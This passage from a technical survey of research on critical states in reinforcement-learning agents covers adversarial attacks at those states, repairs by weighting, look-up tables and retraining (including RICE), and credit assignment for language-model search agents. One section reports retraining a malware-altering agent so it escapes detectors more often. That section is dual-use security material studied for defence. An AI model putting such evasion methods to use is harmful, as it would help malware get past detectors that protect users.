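SCRIM treats all errors within the bound, and no others, as possible, so the bound is an all-or-nothing version of the chance in the earlier product. Commands range from −1 to 1 on each axis. The bound was 0.2 for hammering a nail, 0.005 for stacking cubes and turning a faucet, and 0.002 for inserting a peg.

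In the hammer task, SCRIM identified the alignment before the grasp as critical, but two value-based measures missed it. One was Huang and colleagues' value gap, which is the best action value minus the average, and the other was the variance of the action values. Both need accurate values for the whole range of actions, while SCRIM needs them only near the actions the policy takes. Simpler rules also failed. For example, the distance to the hammer couldn't distinguish between the steps after the grasp because it no longer changed.

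### Do small errors matter where SCRIM predicts?

Ciftci and colleagues checked the scores by disturbing the robot at only some of its steps. The table shows how many percentage points its success rate fell:

| Task | Steps disturbed | Adversary, high-scoring steps | Adversary, random steps | Random error, high-scoring steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StackCube | 5% | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| TurnFaucet | 5% | 13 | 4 | 0 |
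| PegInsertion | 30% | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| Hammer | 10% | 20 | 1 | 3 |

The adversary did at least twice as much damage at high-scoring steps as at random ones. Random errors within the same bound did almost no damage, even at the high-scoring steps, so a developer who tested those steps with random noise would wrongly conclude that they were safe.

Random errors still add up. When applied at every step of StackCube, they cut the success rate from 72% to 24%. SCRIM scores are therefore a poor guide to the harm from a long run of small random errors.

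The scores also depend on a well-trained critic and adversary. In every task except Hammer, using versions saved halfway through training reduced the damage at high-scoring steps to between 1 and 5 points, no more than the damage at random steps.

### Using the scores to train robots

Ordinary imitation training gives every recorded state the same weight. Ciftci and colleagues justify giving critical states more weight with a bound on how far the robot's return can fall below the expert's:

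$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\le\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_E}\Big[C_\epsilon(s)\,\lVert\pi(s)-\pi_E(s)\rVert^2\Big]+\text{higher-order terms}$$

Here π_E is the expert's policy, π is the robot's, and d_E describes how often the expert visits each state. The bound multiplies the squared copying error in each state by that state's criticality, so the same error counts ten times as much in a state that is ten times as critical.

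The proof assumes that the value changes smoothly around the expert's action and that no nearby action is better. The first assumption is doubtful for robots that grasp and push objects, since contact makes outcomes change abruptly. The proof also uses exact values, which SCRIM only approximates, so Ciftci and colleagues present the bound as motivation for their method, not as a guarantee.

They tried two uses of the scores. In one, they trained on all the recorded states but gave high-scoring ones more weight. In the other, they kept only a quarter of the states, favoring high-scoring ones, and trained normally. These are the success rates in percent:

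| Task | All data, equal weights | All data, SCRIM weights | Random quarter | Quarter chosen with SCRIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StackCube, simulated | 68 | 91 | 73 | 83 |
| TurnFaucet, simulated | 39 | 47 | 41 | 43 |
| PegInsertion, simulated | 26 | 25 | 14 | 13 |
| Hammer, simulated | 61 | 83 | 60 | 77 |
| Average, simulated | 48.5 | 61.5 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| StackCube, real robot | 56 | 76 | 52 | 68 |
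| TapeHang, real robot | 56 | 88 | 48 | 60 |

Weighting by best-minus-average gave an average of 46.0% in simulation, slightly below equal weights, and using it to choose a quarter of the data gave 48.5%. The local measure was therefore clearly more useful for this purpose.

The gains from weighting in simulated StackCube and Hammer are too large to be due to chance. With 100 test runs per policy, the eight-point gain in TurnFaucet could be due to chance. The real-robot figures come from only 25 runs each. The rise from 14 successes to 22 in TapeHang, where the robot hangs a roll of tape on a hook, is fairly convincing, but the other three comparisons could easily be due to chance.

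The simulated results also come from favorable settings. With four other values of ε, StackCube's success rate was 73% to 83%, still higher than with equal weights, but TurnFaucet's was 37% to 42%, about the same as with equal weights.

Weighting didn't help on PegInsertion, and using only a quarter of the data roughly halved the success rate no matter how the states were chosen. Ciftci and colleagues explain that weighting helps only if the robot copies the expert less accurately in critical states than elsewhere. Weighting also can't teach the robot a recovery that isn't in any demonstration.

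Training the adversary requires practice in which the robot fails on purpose. On the real robot, 50 attempts were enough for StackCube and 150 for TapeHang. Using those attempts instead to train a second network to correct the robot's actions raised StackCube's success rate only to 60% and cut TapeHang's to 4%. Ciftci and colleagues argue that harmful changes are easier to find than helpful ones. Hammer was a partial exception in simulation, where correction reached 79% and SCRIM weighting 74% with equal practice.

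The practice can also happen in a simulated copy of the task. In a reconstruction of StackCube, weighting raised the success rate from 40% to 66%. Ciftci and colleagues have not yet tested whether this improvement carries over to the real robot.

### When the agent is already failing

Unlike SCRIM, which uses an expert's action as its baseline, true criticality uses the agent's own policy. If the agent is already failing, random actions barely reduce its reward, so true criticality can be low even when a better action would prevent the failure, as with the flawed Pong agent.

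As an invented example, suppose an agent has 18 actions, and surviving the next shot is worth 1. Compare three situations, using correct action values:

| Situation | Actions that save the agent | True criticality of one random action | Best minus average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent is doomed | 0 of 18 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent picks a fatal action | 1 of 18 | −0.06 | 0.94 |
| The agent picks the saving action | 1 of 18 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

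The fatal mistake and the hopeless position have almost the same true criticality. Grushin and colleagues estimate true criticality to within 0.2, so their test couldn't distinguish the two. Yet a supervisor could prevent the mistake but can do nothing about the hopeless position.

Grushin and colleagues observe that proxy criticality usually stays high in such cases. They explain that the agent picked the fatal action because it had worked in similar situations. Its policy is better in those situations, so a random action there would hurt performance, and the agent has learned to prefer some actions strongly. That preference carries over to the situation where it fails. A comparison with true criticality would count the high proxy score as a false positive, even though a supervisor needs that warning.

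The warning isn't always early. In Beamrider, with a tolerated loss of 1, the A3C agent's safety margin had already dropped to 3.42, well below its average, four steps before its ship was destroyed. The APE-X agent's margin was still 4.50 four steps before destruction, close to its average, and didn't fall to 2.50 until two steps before. The proxy can also fail completely, since an agent that has never learned that a kind of situation is dangerous may have no strong preference between actions there. Grushin and colleagues leave a better definition of true criticality to future work.

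### Random, worst or slightly wrong?

Which states count as critical depends on the errors that someone is worried about. Suppose a robot chooses a sideways movement between −1 and 1, and 0 is correct. The last three columns of this invented example show the chance of failure after a random action, after the worst action, and after the worst error of up to 0.05:

| State | Movements that cause failure | Random | Worst | Worst small error |
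| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving near a wall | Below −0.9 | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Carrying a glass along a narrow shelf | Below −0.2 or above 0.2 | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Lining up with a handle | From −0.05 to −0.03 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

If the robot makes a slight error at the handle, it gets a weak grip, while if it makes a larger one, it misses the handle completely and can try again. Random replacement therefore ranks this state last, although a well-trained robot is most likely to fail there.

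Random replacement is the right test for untargeted faults, such as a broken controller that sends arbitrary commands. It also suits an analyst who wants to compare rankings without relying on the agent's value estimates, provided the agent is competent.

Someone guarding against an intruder who can set the agent's actions should consider the worst action instead. This requires accurate value estimates, because the action the agent rates worst may be harmless. It also does little to distinguish between states when almost every state has a fatal action, as in the table.

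For a developer training a precise robot, the worst small error is the most useful of the three, as long as the bound on the error's size matches the errors the robot makes. No state looks critical if the bound is too small, and every state looks critical if it is too large.

None of these measures is enough for an attacker who disturbs observations, or for a developer defending against one. Both need to know how likely a disturbance is to change the agent's action and how much return the change would lose. A developer can measure the combined effect in a simulator by disturbing the agent's observations at one candidate state at a time and recording the average drop in return.

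## Can an agent be repaired at its critical states?

Repairing an agent at a critical state is harder than attacking it there, because an attacker only has to make the agent do something worse, while a developer has to find a better action and get the agent to take it without spoiling its behavior elsewhere. Researchers have tried storing better actions in a table, hiding distracting information, retraining the agent from its critical states and correcting the reward it learns from. Most repairs to strong agents have raised their win rates by less than three percentage points, whereas attacks guided by the same rankings of states often lowered them by 30 or more.

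### A table of better actions

Guo and colleagues built a simple repair from games that the agent had lost:

1. Use EDGE to find the five consecutive steps that mattered most in each lost game.
2. Replay the game up to those steps, take random actions there, and let the agent finish. Do this ten times for each game.
3. If a replay ends in a win, store the states and random actions from those steps in a look-up table.
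4. In new games, take the stored action whenever the current state is in the table. Otherwise, follow the original policy.

In games with continuous states, two states almost never match exactly, so Guo and colleagues treat them as the same if the differences between their features add up to less than 0.0001. They still expect some matches because games played by the same agent tend to be similar.

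They tested the repair with rankings from EDGE and four other methods, playing 500 games each time. These are the changes in win rate, in percentage points:

| Source of the ranking | Pong | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Kick-And-Defend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDGE | +2.75 | +2.91 | +1.21 |
| RUDDER | +1.89 | +1.76 | +0.96 |
| Saliency scores | −1.13 | +0.92 | +1.17 |
| Attention network | −0.58 | +0.44 | +0.57 |
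| Rationale Net | −3.66 | +1.68 | +1.21 |

Three of the five tables made the Pong agent worse. Guo and colleagues explain that a table can override the policy in states where the policy was doing fine. A win also doesn't prove that all five random actions were good, since one may have saved the game while the others had no effect or hurt. Guo and colleagues suggest following the table only some of the time.

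Ten random attempts are likely to find only simple corrections. Pong has six actions. If correcting a lost game required one particular action at one of the five steps, ten replays would find it 84% of the time. If it required particular actions at two steps, the chance would fall to 25%, and at three steps to less than 5%. The search is even harder for the simulated robots, because each of their actions consists of 17 numbers.

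The table also suggests that a ranking's usefulness for attack doesn't reliably predict its usefulness for repair. In Kick-And-Defend, an attack based on Rationale Net's ranking did about a sixth as much damage as one based on EDGE's, but the two rankings were equally useful for repair.

Cheng and colleagues later tried the same repair on the two robot games with four different rankings. The repair gained nothing in Kick-And-Defend and at most 0.75 points in You-Shall-Not-Pass. With EDGE's own ranking, it gained nothing in either game.

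### Hiding the opponent

Guo and colleagues' other repair changed what the agent saw. It hid the runner's opponent in You-Shall-Not-Pass at critical steps, which raised the runner's win rate by 35.30 points. The idea came from comparing games that the runner won and lost. The opponent dropped to the ground in both, but EDGE gave those steps the highest weights only in the lost games. Guo and colleagues guessed that the runner would be less distracted if it couldn't see these movements.

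This repair doesn't require finding a better action. The runner had already learned to run, and hiding the opponent let it do so. But a runner that can't see its opponent can't dodge one that actually blocks its path, so the gain may not carry over to ordinary opponents. Comparing this runner with one that never sees its opponent could show how much the timing contributed.

### Retraining from critical states

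Cheng and colleagues replaced the table with further training. They used StateMask to find the most critical run of steps in each recorded game, replayed the game up to the start of that run, and trained the agent from there to the end. The agent can then try many actions and apply what it learns to similar states, which a table can't do.

For well-trained agents, the gains were still small: 1.87 points in Pong, 2.42 in You-Shall-Not-Pass, 2.40 in Connect 4 and 0.47 in DouDizhu. Cheng and colleagues didn't try to repair the agents for CartPole, Breakthrough and StarCraft II, because those agents were already close to optimal.

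They then repeated the experiment with weaker agents, most of them from halfway through training. The table compares StateMask's ranking with those of EDGE, Value-max and LazyMDP, in percentage points:

| Game | Strong agent, StateMask | Strong agent, other rankings | Weak agent, StateMask | Weak agent, other rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | +1.87 | +0.53 to +1.47 | +13.60 | +5.40 to +12.00 |
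| Kick-And-Defend | +1.37 | +0.70 to +1.03 | +10.26 | +4.78 to +8.43 |
| Connect 4 | +2.40 | +1.33 to +2.00 | +37.60 | +24.80 to +36.20 |
| Breakthrough | – | – | +69.00 | +65.80 to +68.80 |

StateMask's ranking gave the largest gain every time, but for the weak agents the choice of ranking often made little difference. In Breakthrough, even Value-max's ranking gave a gain of 65.80 points, although it tends to select moments when the result is already settled. A half-trained agent improves with almost any further training. Cheng and colleagues didn't compare the rankings with the same amount of ordinary training, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the improvement came from choosing critical states.

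### Finding out whether a critical decision is wrong

Yu and colleagues used AIRS to repair a simulated self-driving car in a similar way. They retrained it on the most important steps of its recorded trips and tested it on 500 new trips. The share of trips in which the car arrived without a collision rose from 80% to 100%. This experiment also had no comparison with ordinary retraining.

They repaired a cryptocurrency-mining agent without retraining it. The agent practices "selfish mining", which means keeping newly mined blocks secret and releasing them when this earns more than publishing them at once. Yu and colleagues took the five states that AIRS selected most often. For each one, they made the agent take a random action other than its usual choice whenever it reached that state, and measured the change in its average reward:

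| State | Change in reward |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.187 |
| 2 | −0.443 |
| 3 | +0.271 |
| 4 | −0.240 |
| 5 | −0.064 |

The agent was making a poor choice in states 1 and 3, and a good one in the other three. Changing its action in both 1 and 3 raised the reward by 0.301. AIRS had marked all five states as important, but only the experiment showed which needed repair. Yu and colleagues note that this kind of trial and error is practical only when there are few possible actions.

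Sometimes the fault is in the task. In the failed network attack, AIRS highlighted a step where the agent had started attacking machines it already controlled. Yu and colleagues traced this to two errors in the reward of Microsoft's simulator. The simulator left out the intended penalty for each action, and it rewarded the agent for attacks between machines it already controlled.

They corrected the errors and trained new agents. The success rate rose from 89.3% to 99.7% in one network layout and from 80.5% to 92.5% in another. Correcting only the second error slightly lowered the success rate in the second layout, perhaps because the agent then received rewards too rarely to learn well. Microsoft acknowledged both findings.

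### Restarting from a mixture of states

*RICE* is aimed at agents that have stopped improving. Such an agent may have settled into a strategy that is better than any slight variation of it but worse than something quite different. More training of the same kind then achieves little. The RICE method changes where the agent's practice episodes start and rewards it for exploring:

1. With probability p, run the original agent for one episode, find the most important state with a mask, and start the practice episode there. Otherwise, start it in the normal way.
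2. Let the agent play, and add a bonus to its reward for reaching unfamiliar states.
3. Update the agent with PPO, then repeat.

The reward during this training is

$$R'(s_t,a_t)=R(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\lVert f(s_{t+1})-\hat f(s_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

where f is a neural network with fixed, random weights, and f̂ is a second network that learns to predict f's output. The prediction is poor in states that the agent has rarely visited, so the bonus is large there. As the agent returns to a state, f̂ improves and the bonus fades. The weight λ balances exploration against the task's own reward.

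Cheng and colleagues' retraining corresponds to p = 1 without the bonus, and it has a weakness that *RICE* demonstrates with a malware-altering agent, of the kind that researchers use to test detectors. The table shows how often the malware escaped detection in 500 attempts:

| Training | Starting point of the test | Escaped detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original agent | Normal | 33.8% |
| Ordinary further training | Normal | 38.8% |
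| From critical states only | Critical states | 50.8% |
| From critical states only | Normal | 36.2% |
| From a mixture | Normal | 58.4% |
| From a mixture, with exploration | Normal | 68.2% |

The agent trained only from critical states had overfitted. It did well when the test began in those states, but from the normal start it did no better than an agent with ordinary further training. Its retraining never included the opening of the task, but changed its behavior there too because the same network chooses its actions at every step. The original agent almost always added bytes to unused space in the program. After retraining from critical states, it almost always changed the program's timestamp, even from the normal start. The agent trained on the mixture used both actions.

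In *RICE*'s other tests, setting p to 0.25 or 0.5 usually worked best, while p = 0 and p = 1 both gave poor results.

### Does the choice of states matter?

*RICE* also runs its full method with restarts from randomly chosen states, a control that the earlier retraining experiments lacked. The first four columns of results below show the agent before repair and after three other kinds of retraining. The figures are average rewards, except in the malware task, where they are percentages of successful attempts.

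| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | Critical states only | RICE with random states | RICE with critical states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Network defense | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Selfish mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.53 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Malware | 42.20 | 49.33 | 50.13 | 48.60 | 57.53 |
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |

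In driving, restarting only from critical states made the agent worse, and random restarts helped less than ordinary further training. The full method with critical states gained 6.73, more than twice as much as any alternative. In network defense, the full method with critical states was the only one of the four that clearly improved the agent. These results are good evidence that a ranking can help with repair, since the two RICE columns differ only in how the method chose its restart states.

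In Hopper, where a one-legged robot must hop forward, the choice of states barely mattered. Restarting from random states achieved 86% of the gain from restarting at critical ones, and the difference of 15 was smaller than the standard deviation of the random-restart results (39). The robot repeats much the same movement throughout an episode, so almost any restart may let it practice what it needs.

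*RICE* also examined a single driving failure. The car had crossed two lanes into the path of another car and later collided with it. The mask ranked the lane change highest rather than the collision. After retraining, the car took another route.

The highest success rate in the malware task came from correcting the reward. The mask gave high importance only to the first of several identical actions in a row, although the agent had received a similar reward for each. The reward compared each new version of the malware with the original instead of the previous version, so it kept rewarding a change the agent had already made. Most of the intermediate rewards were also close to zero. After correcting both problems, *RICE* trained a new agent that escaped detection 72.0% of the time, up from 42.2%. Retraining the agent under the faulty reward had raised the rate only to 57.5%.

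### What the theoretical guarantee assumes

*RICE* also gives a mathematical argument for restarting from critical states. Let π* be the best possible policy, π′ the retrained one and ρ the normal distribution of starting states. Then the retrained policy's shortfall satisfies

$$V^{\pi^*}(\rho)-V^{\pi'}(\rho)\le O\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left\lVert\frac{d_\rho^{\pi^*}}{d_\rho^{\hat\pi}}\right\rVert_\infty\right)$$

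Here ε limits how much the retrained policy could still gain, on average, by changing a single action. The last factor is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the best policy visits a state to how often the restarts select it. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a state that makes up 1% of the restarts, the ratio there is 10. The bound is therefore tighter when the restarts cover the states that the best policy visits.

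The argument needs three assumptions:

- In every state, a random action is on average no better than following the original policy.
- The original agent already visits every state that the best policy visits.
- If one policy earns more than another, it also covers the best policy's states at least as well.

*RICE* then argues that choosing states by importance is equivalent to sampling them from a better policy than the original. Under the third assumption, these states give a tighter bound than randomly chosen ones.

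The third assumption can easily fail. Suppose the best route through a maze goes left. One agent wanders in both directions and earns little, while another always goes right and earns a moderate reward. The second agent is better, but it never sees the states on the best route. *RICE* supports this assumption only with a two-state example.

The bound also doesn't match the method well, because the method restarts from the single most important state of each episode and may never select some of the states on the best route. The ratio for those states would be infinite, and the bound would guarantee nothing. Even when the ratio is finite, the bound includes the factor 1/(1−γ)², which equals 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The comparison with random restarts supports the method much more strongly than the bound does.

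The second assumption matters in practice. *RICE* tested a "cold start" with Mountain Car, in which a car has to climb out of a valley. After a million training steps, the original agent was still mostly stuck near its starting point. A mask can't find a turning point in episodes where nothing the agent does brings it closer to the goal, so the restarts didn't help. The method did no better than the exploration bonus alone.

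In a well-trained agent, by contrast, the most critical state may be one where the agent already chooses the best action, so further practice there teaches it nothing. *RICE* suggests filtering out such states, for example by checking whether the policy is still changing there. The method also needs a simulator that can return to a chosen state, or an agent that can learn to reach it again.

### Why is repair so much harder than attack?

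Cheng and colleagues lowered their Pong agent's win rate by almost 85 percentage points when they attacked it, but raised it by less than two when they retrained it with the same kind of ranking. Part of the reason is that the agent already won about 91% of its rounds, so no repair could have gained more than about nine points. Retraining removed roughly a fifth of its losses.

Limited room for improvement doesn't explain every result. The heaviest attacks on the runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass lowered its win rate by about 62 points. That probably brought it to zero, which would mean the runner lost about 38% of its games without an attack. Retraining raised its win rate by only 2.42 points.

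Breaking a task is also easier than completing it. Suppose an agent has to make ten critical decisions correctly and gets each one right 99% of the time. It succeeds in 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, of its attempts. An attacker who spoils any one decision reduces the success rate to zero, while a developer who makes one decision perfect raises it only to 0.99⁹, or 91.4%. To reach 100%, the developer would have to perfect all ten.

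If success requires k decisions and the agent gets each one right with probability q, making one decision always wrong lowers the success rate by q^k, while making it always right raises the rate by q^(k−1)(1 − q). The ratio of the loss to the gain is q/(1 − q), which is 99 for the agent above but only 4 for an agent that gets each decision right 80% of the time. With ten decisions, this weaker agent succeeds in 10.7% of its attempts, so training that improves all its decisions at once can greatly increase its success rate.

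The third reason is that a ranking identifies where to act but not what to do there. An attacker can use a random action, which is usually worse than a good agent's choice. A developer has to find out first whether the agent's choice was a mistake, as the mining agent's five states showed, and then which action would be better. Expert demonstrations provide this information, which may be why Ciftci and colleagues' SCRIM scores could raise robots' success rates by 13 points on average in simulation.

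### Attacking the repaired agent

A repair can raise an agent's win rate without making the agent harder to attack, because retraining can change which states are critical or introduce new weaknesses. Ranking the repaired agent's states again and repeating the attack would test for this.

Guo and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues and *RICE* instead judge their repairs by how well the repaired agents perform. Yu and colleagues suggest using AIRS to find and patch an agent's weaknesses against an adversary, but they don't test this. Shefin and colleagues are an exception. In their xSRL study, they attacked the patched agent again, but in states chosen by risk rather than by how much the choice of action mattered.

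The result would depend on the kind of attack. If the attacker forces random actions, the agent's policy doesn't choose the actions at those steps, so a repair can help only by making the agent better at recovering afterwards. Perturbing the agent's observations would test the repaired decision itself. Guo and colleagues' look-up table would probably fail that test in games with continuous states, because changing the features by a total of more than 0.0001 could stop the state from matching its entry, and the agent would go back to its original action.

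### Training language-model agents at critical steps

*CARL*, first released in December 2025, addresses a similar problem in training web-search agents. GRPO, a common method for training language-model agents, has the agent attempt each question several times and compares each result with the average. It then gives every step of an attempt the same credit, so a good search is penalized if the agent later misreads a page and answers wrongly.

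*CARL* measures the criticality of a state by how much the final reward varies when the agent chooses its action there again:

$$C(s_t)=\operatorname{std}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s_t)}\big[R(\tau_{s_t,a'})\big]$$

Here a′ is an action drawn from the agent's own policy, and R is the reward for the attempt that follows. After a′, the agent always takes its most likely continuation, so the variation in R comes from that one choice. Across 294 states from 70 questions, the choice had almost no effect on the result in more than half of the states, while in about 10% the standard deviation of R was above 0.4. States in which the agent chose search terms or a page to open were more critical than those in which it read or answered.

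Measuring this for every state would take too many attempts, so the CARL algorithm uses the entropy of the agent's actions as a proxy. It samples several actions and averages their negative log probability per token, a token being a word or part of a word. A state counts as critical if the entropy is high. Huang and colleagues do the opposite and treat low entropy as the sign of a critical state. They were looking for important decisions that a trained agent had already settled, while CARL looks for decisions that the agent still has to learn. Selecting for high entropy therefore also filters out the solved states that *RICE* warns about. It misses states in which the agent is confident but wrong.

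CARL trains the agent as follows:

1. Let the agent make one or more complete attempts at a question.
2. Go back to the state with the fewest sampled actions relative to its entropy, and continue from there with a new action. Repeat until there are 16 final answers.
3. Estimate each state's expected reward by averaging over the states that followed it.
4. Credit each action with the change in expected reward from the state before it to the state after it.
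5. Update the model only on actions from states where it tried more than one.

For example, if one search leads to a correct answer and another from the same state leads to a wrong one, the state's expected reward is 0.5. The first search gets +0.5 credit and the second gets −0.5. Each new branch adds at most two actions to the update, so 16 answers add at most 32 actions, however long the attempts are.

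With a four-billion-parameter model that could take up to 32 actions, CARL raised the average F1 score on seven question sets from 57.4 to 59.2. F1 here measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer. The model learned from 32 actions per question, 72% fewer than the 115 used by GRPO. But it performed 141 actions per question to collect this data, more than GRPO's 115, so the reduction applies only to the updates.

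In a further test, as in *RICE*'s driving task, going back to earlier states helped only when the method chose them well. With a limit of ten actions, CARL scored 58.4 and GRPO 57.0. When CARL branched at random states instead, its score fell to 56.2, below GRPO's. Updating the model on all actions gave 57.5.

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), released in February, describes a method that also suggests what the agent should have done. A second language model, the reflector, reads what happened after a given state and writes advice for that state. The method adds the advice to the agent's prompt and measures how the probabilities of its actions change. Averaged over n attempts, the change estimates the advantage of each action:

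$$\bar A(s,a)=c(s)+\beta\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\pi'_i(a|s)-\log\pi_0(a|s)\right]$$

π₀ gives the probabilities without the advice and π′ᵢ those with the advice from attempt i. β sets the scale, and c(s) is the same for every action in a state. Ignoring that term, with β = 1, an action whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 gets a score of 1.10, and one that falls from 0.2 to 0.1 gets −0.69. The estimated advantages show both how much the choice in a state matters and which action to prefer.

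The paper proves that for any two policies, there is some reward function under which the change in log probabilities is proportional to an advantage. This is a weak guarantee, since that function need not be the task's reward. The theorem would also apply to changes caused by bad advice.

In one experiment, the agent has to fetch a key at one end of a one-dimensional world and open a door at the other. The correct advantages are known for this task, and the method needed about a hundredth as many attempts to estimate them as averaging sampled returns did. That comparison leaves out the reflector's work in writing advice for every state. The task also suits a language model, which has already learned what keys and doors are for.

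The paper then trains agents to move partway toward the advised policy, which limits the harm from poor advice. In four tasks from BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, these agents performed about as well as agents trained with traditional reinforcement learning, after far fewer attempts. Each task has a short list of possible actions. A web-search agent can write any query it likes, so the method would have to estimate the probabilities from a sample of actions instead of checking every action.
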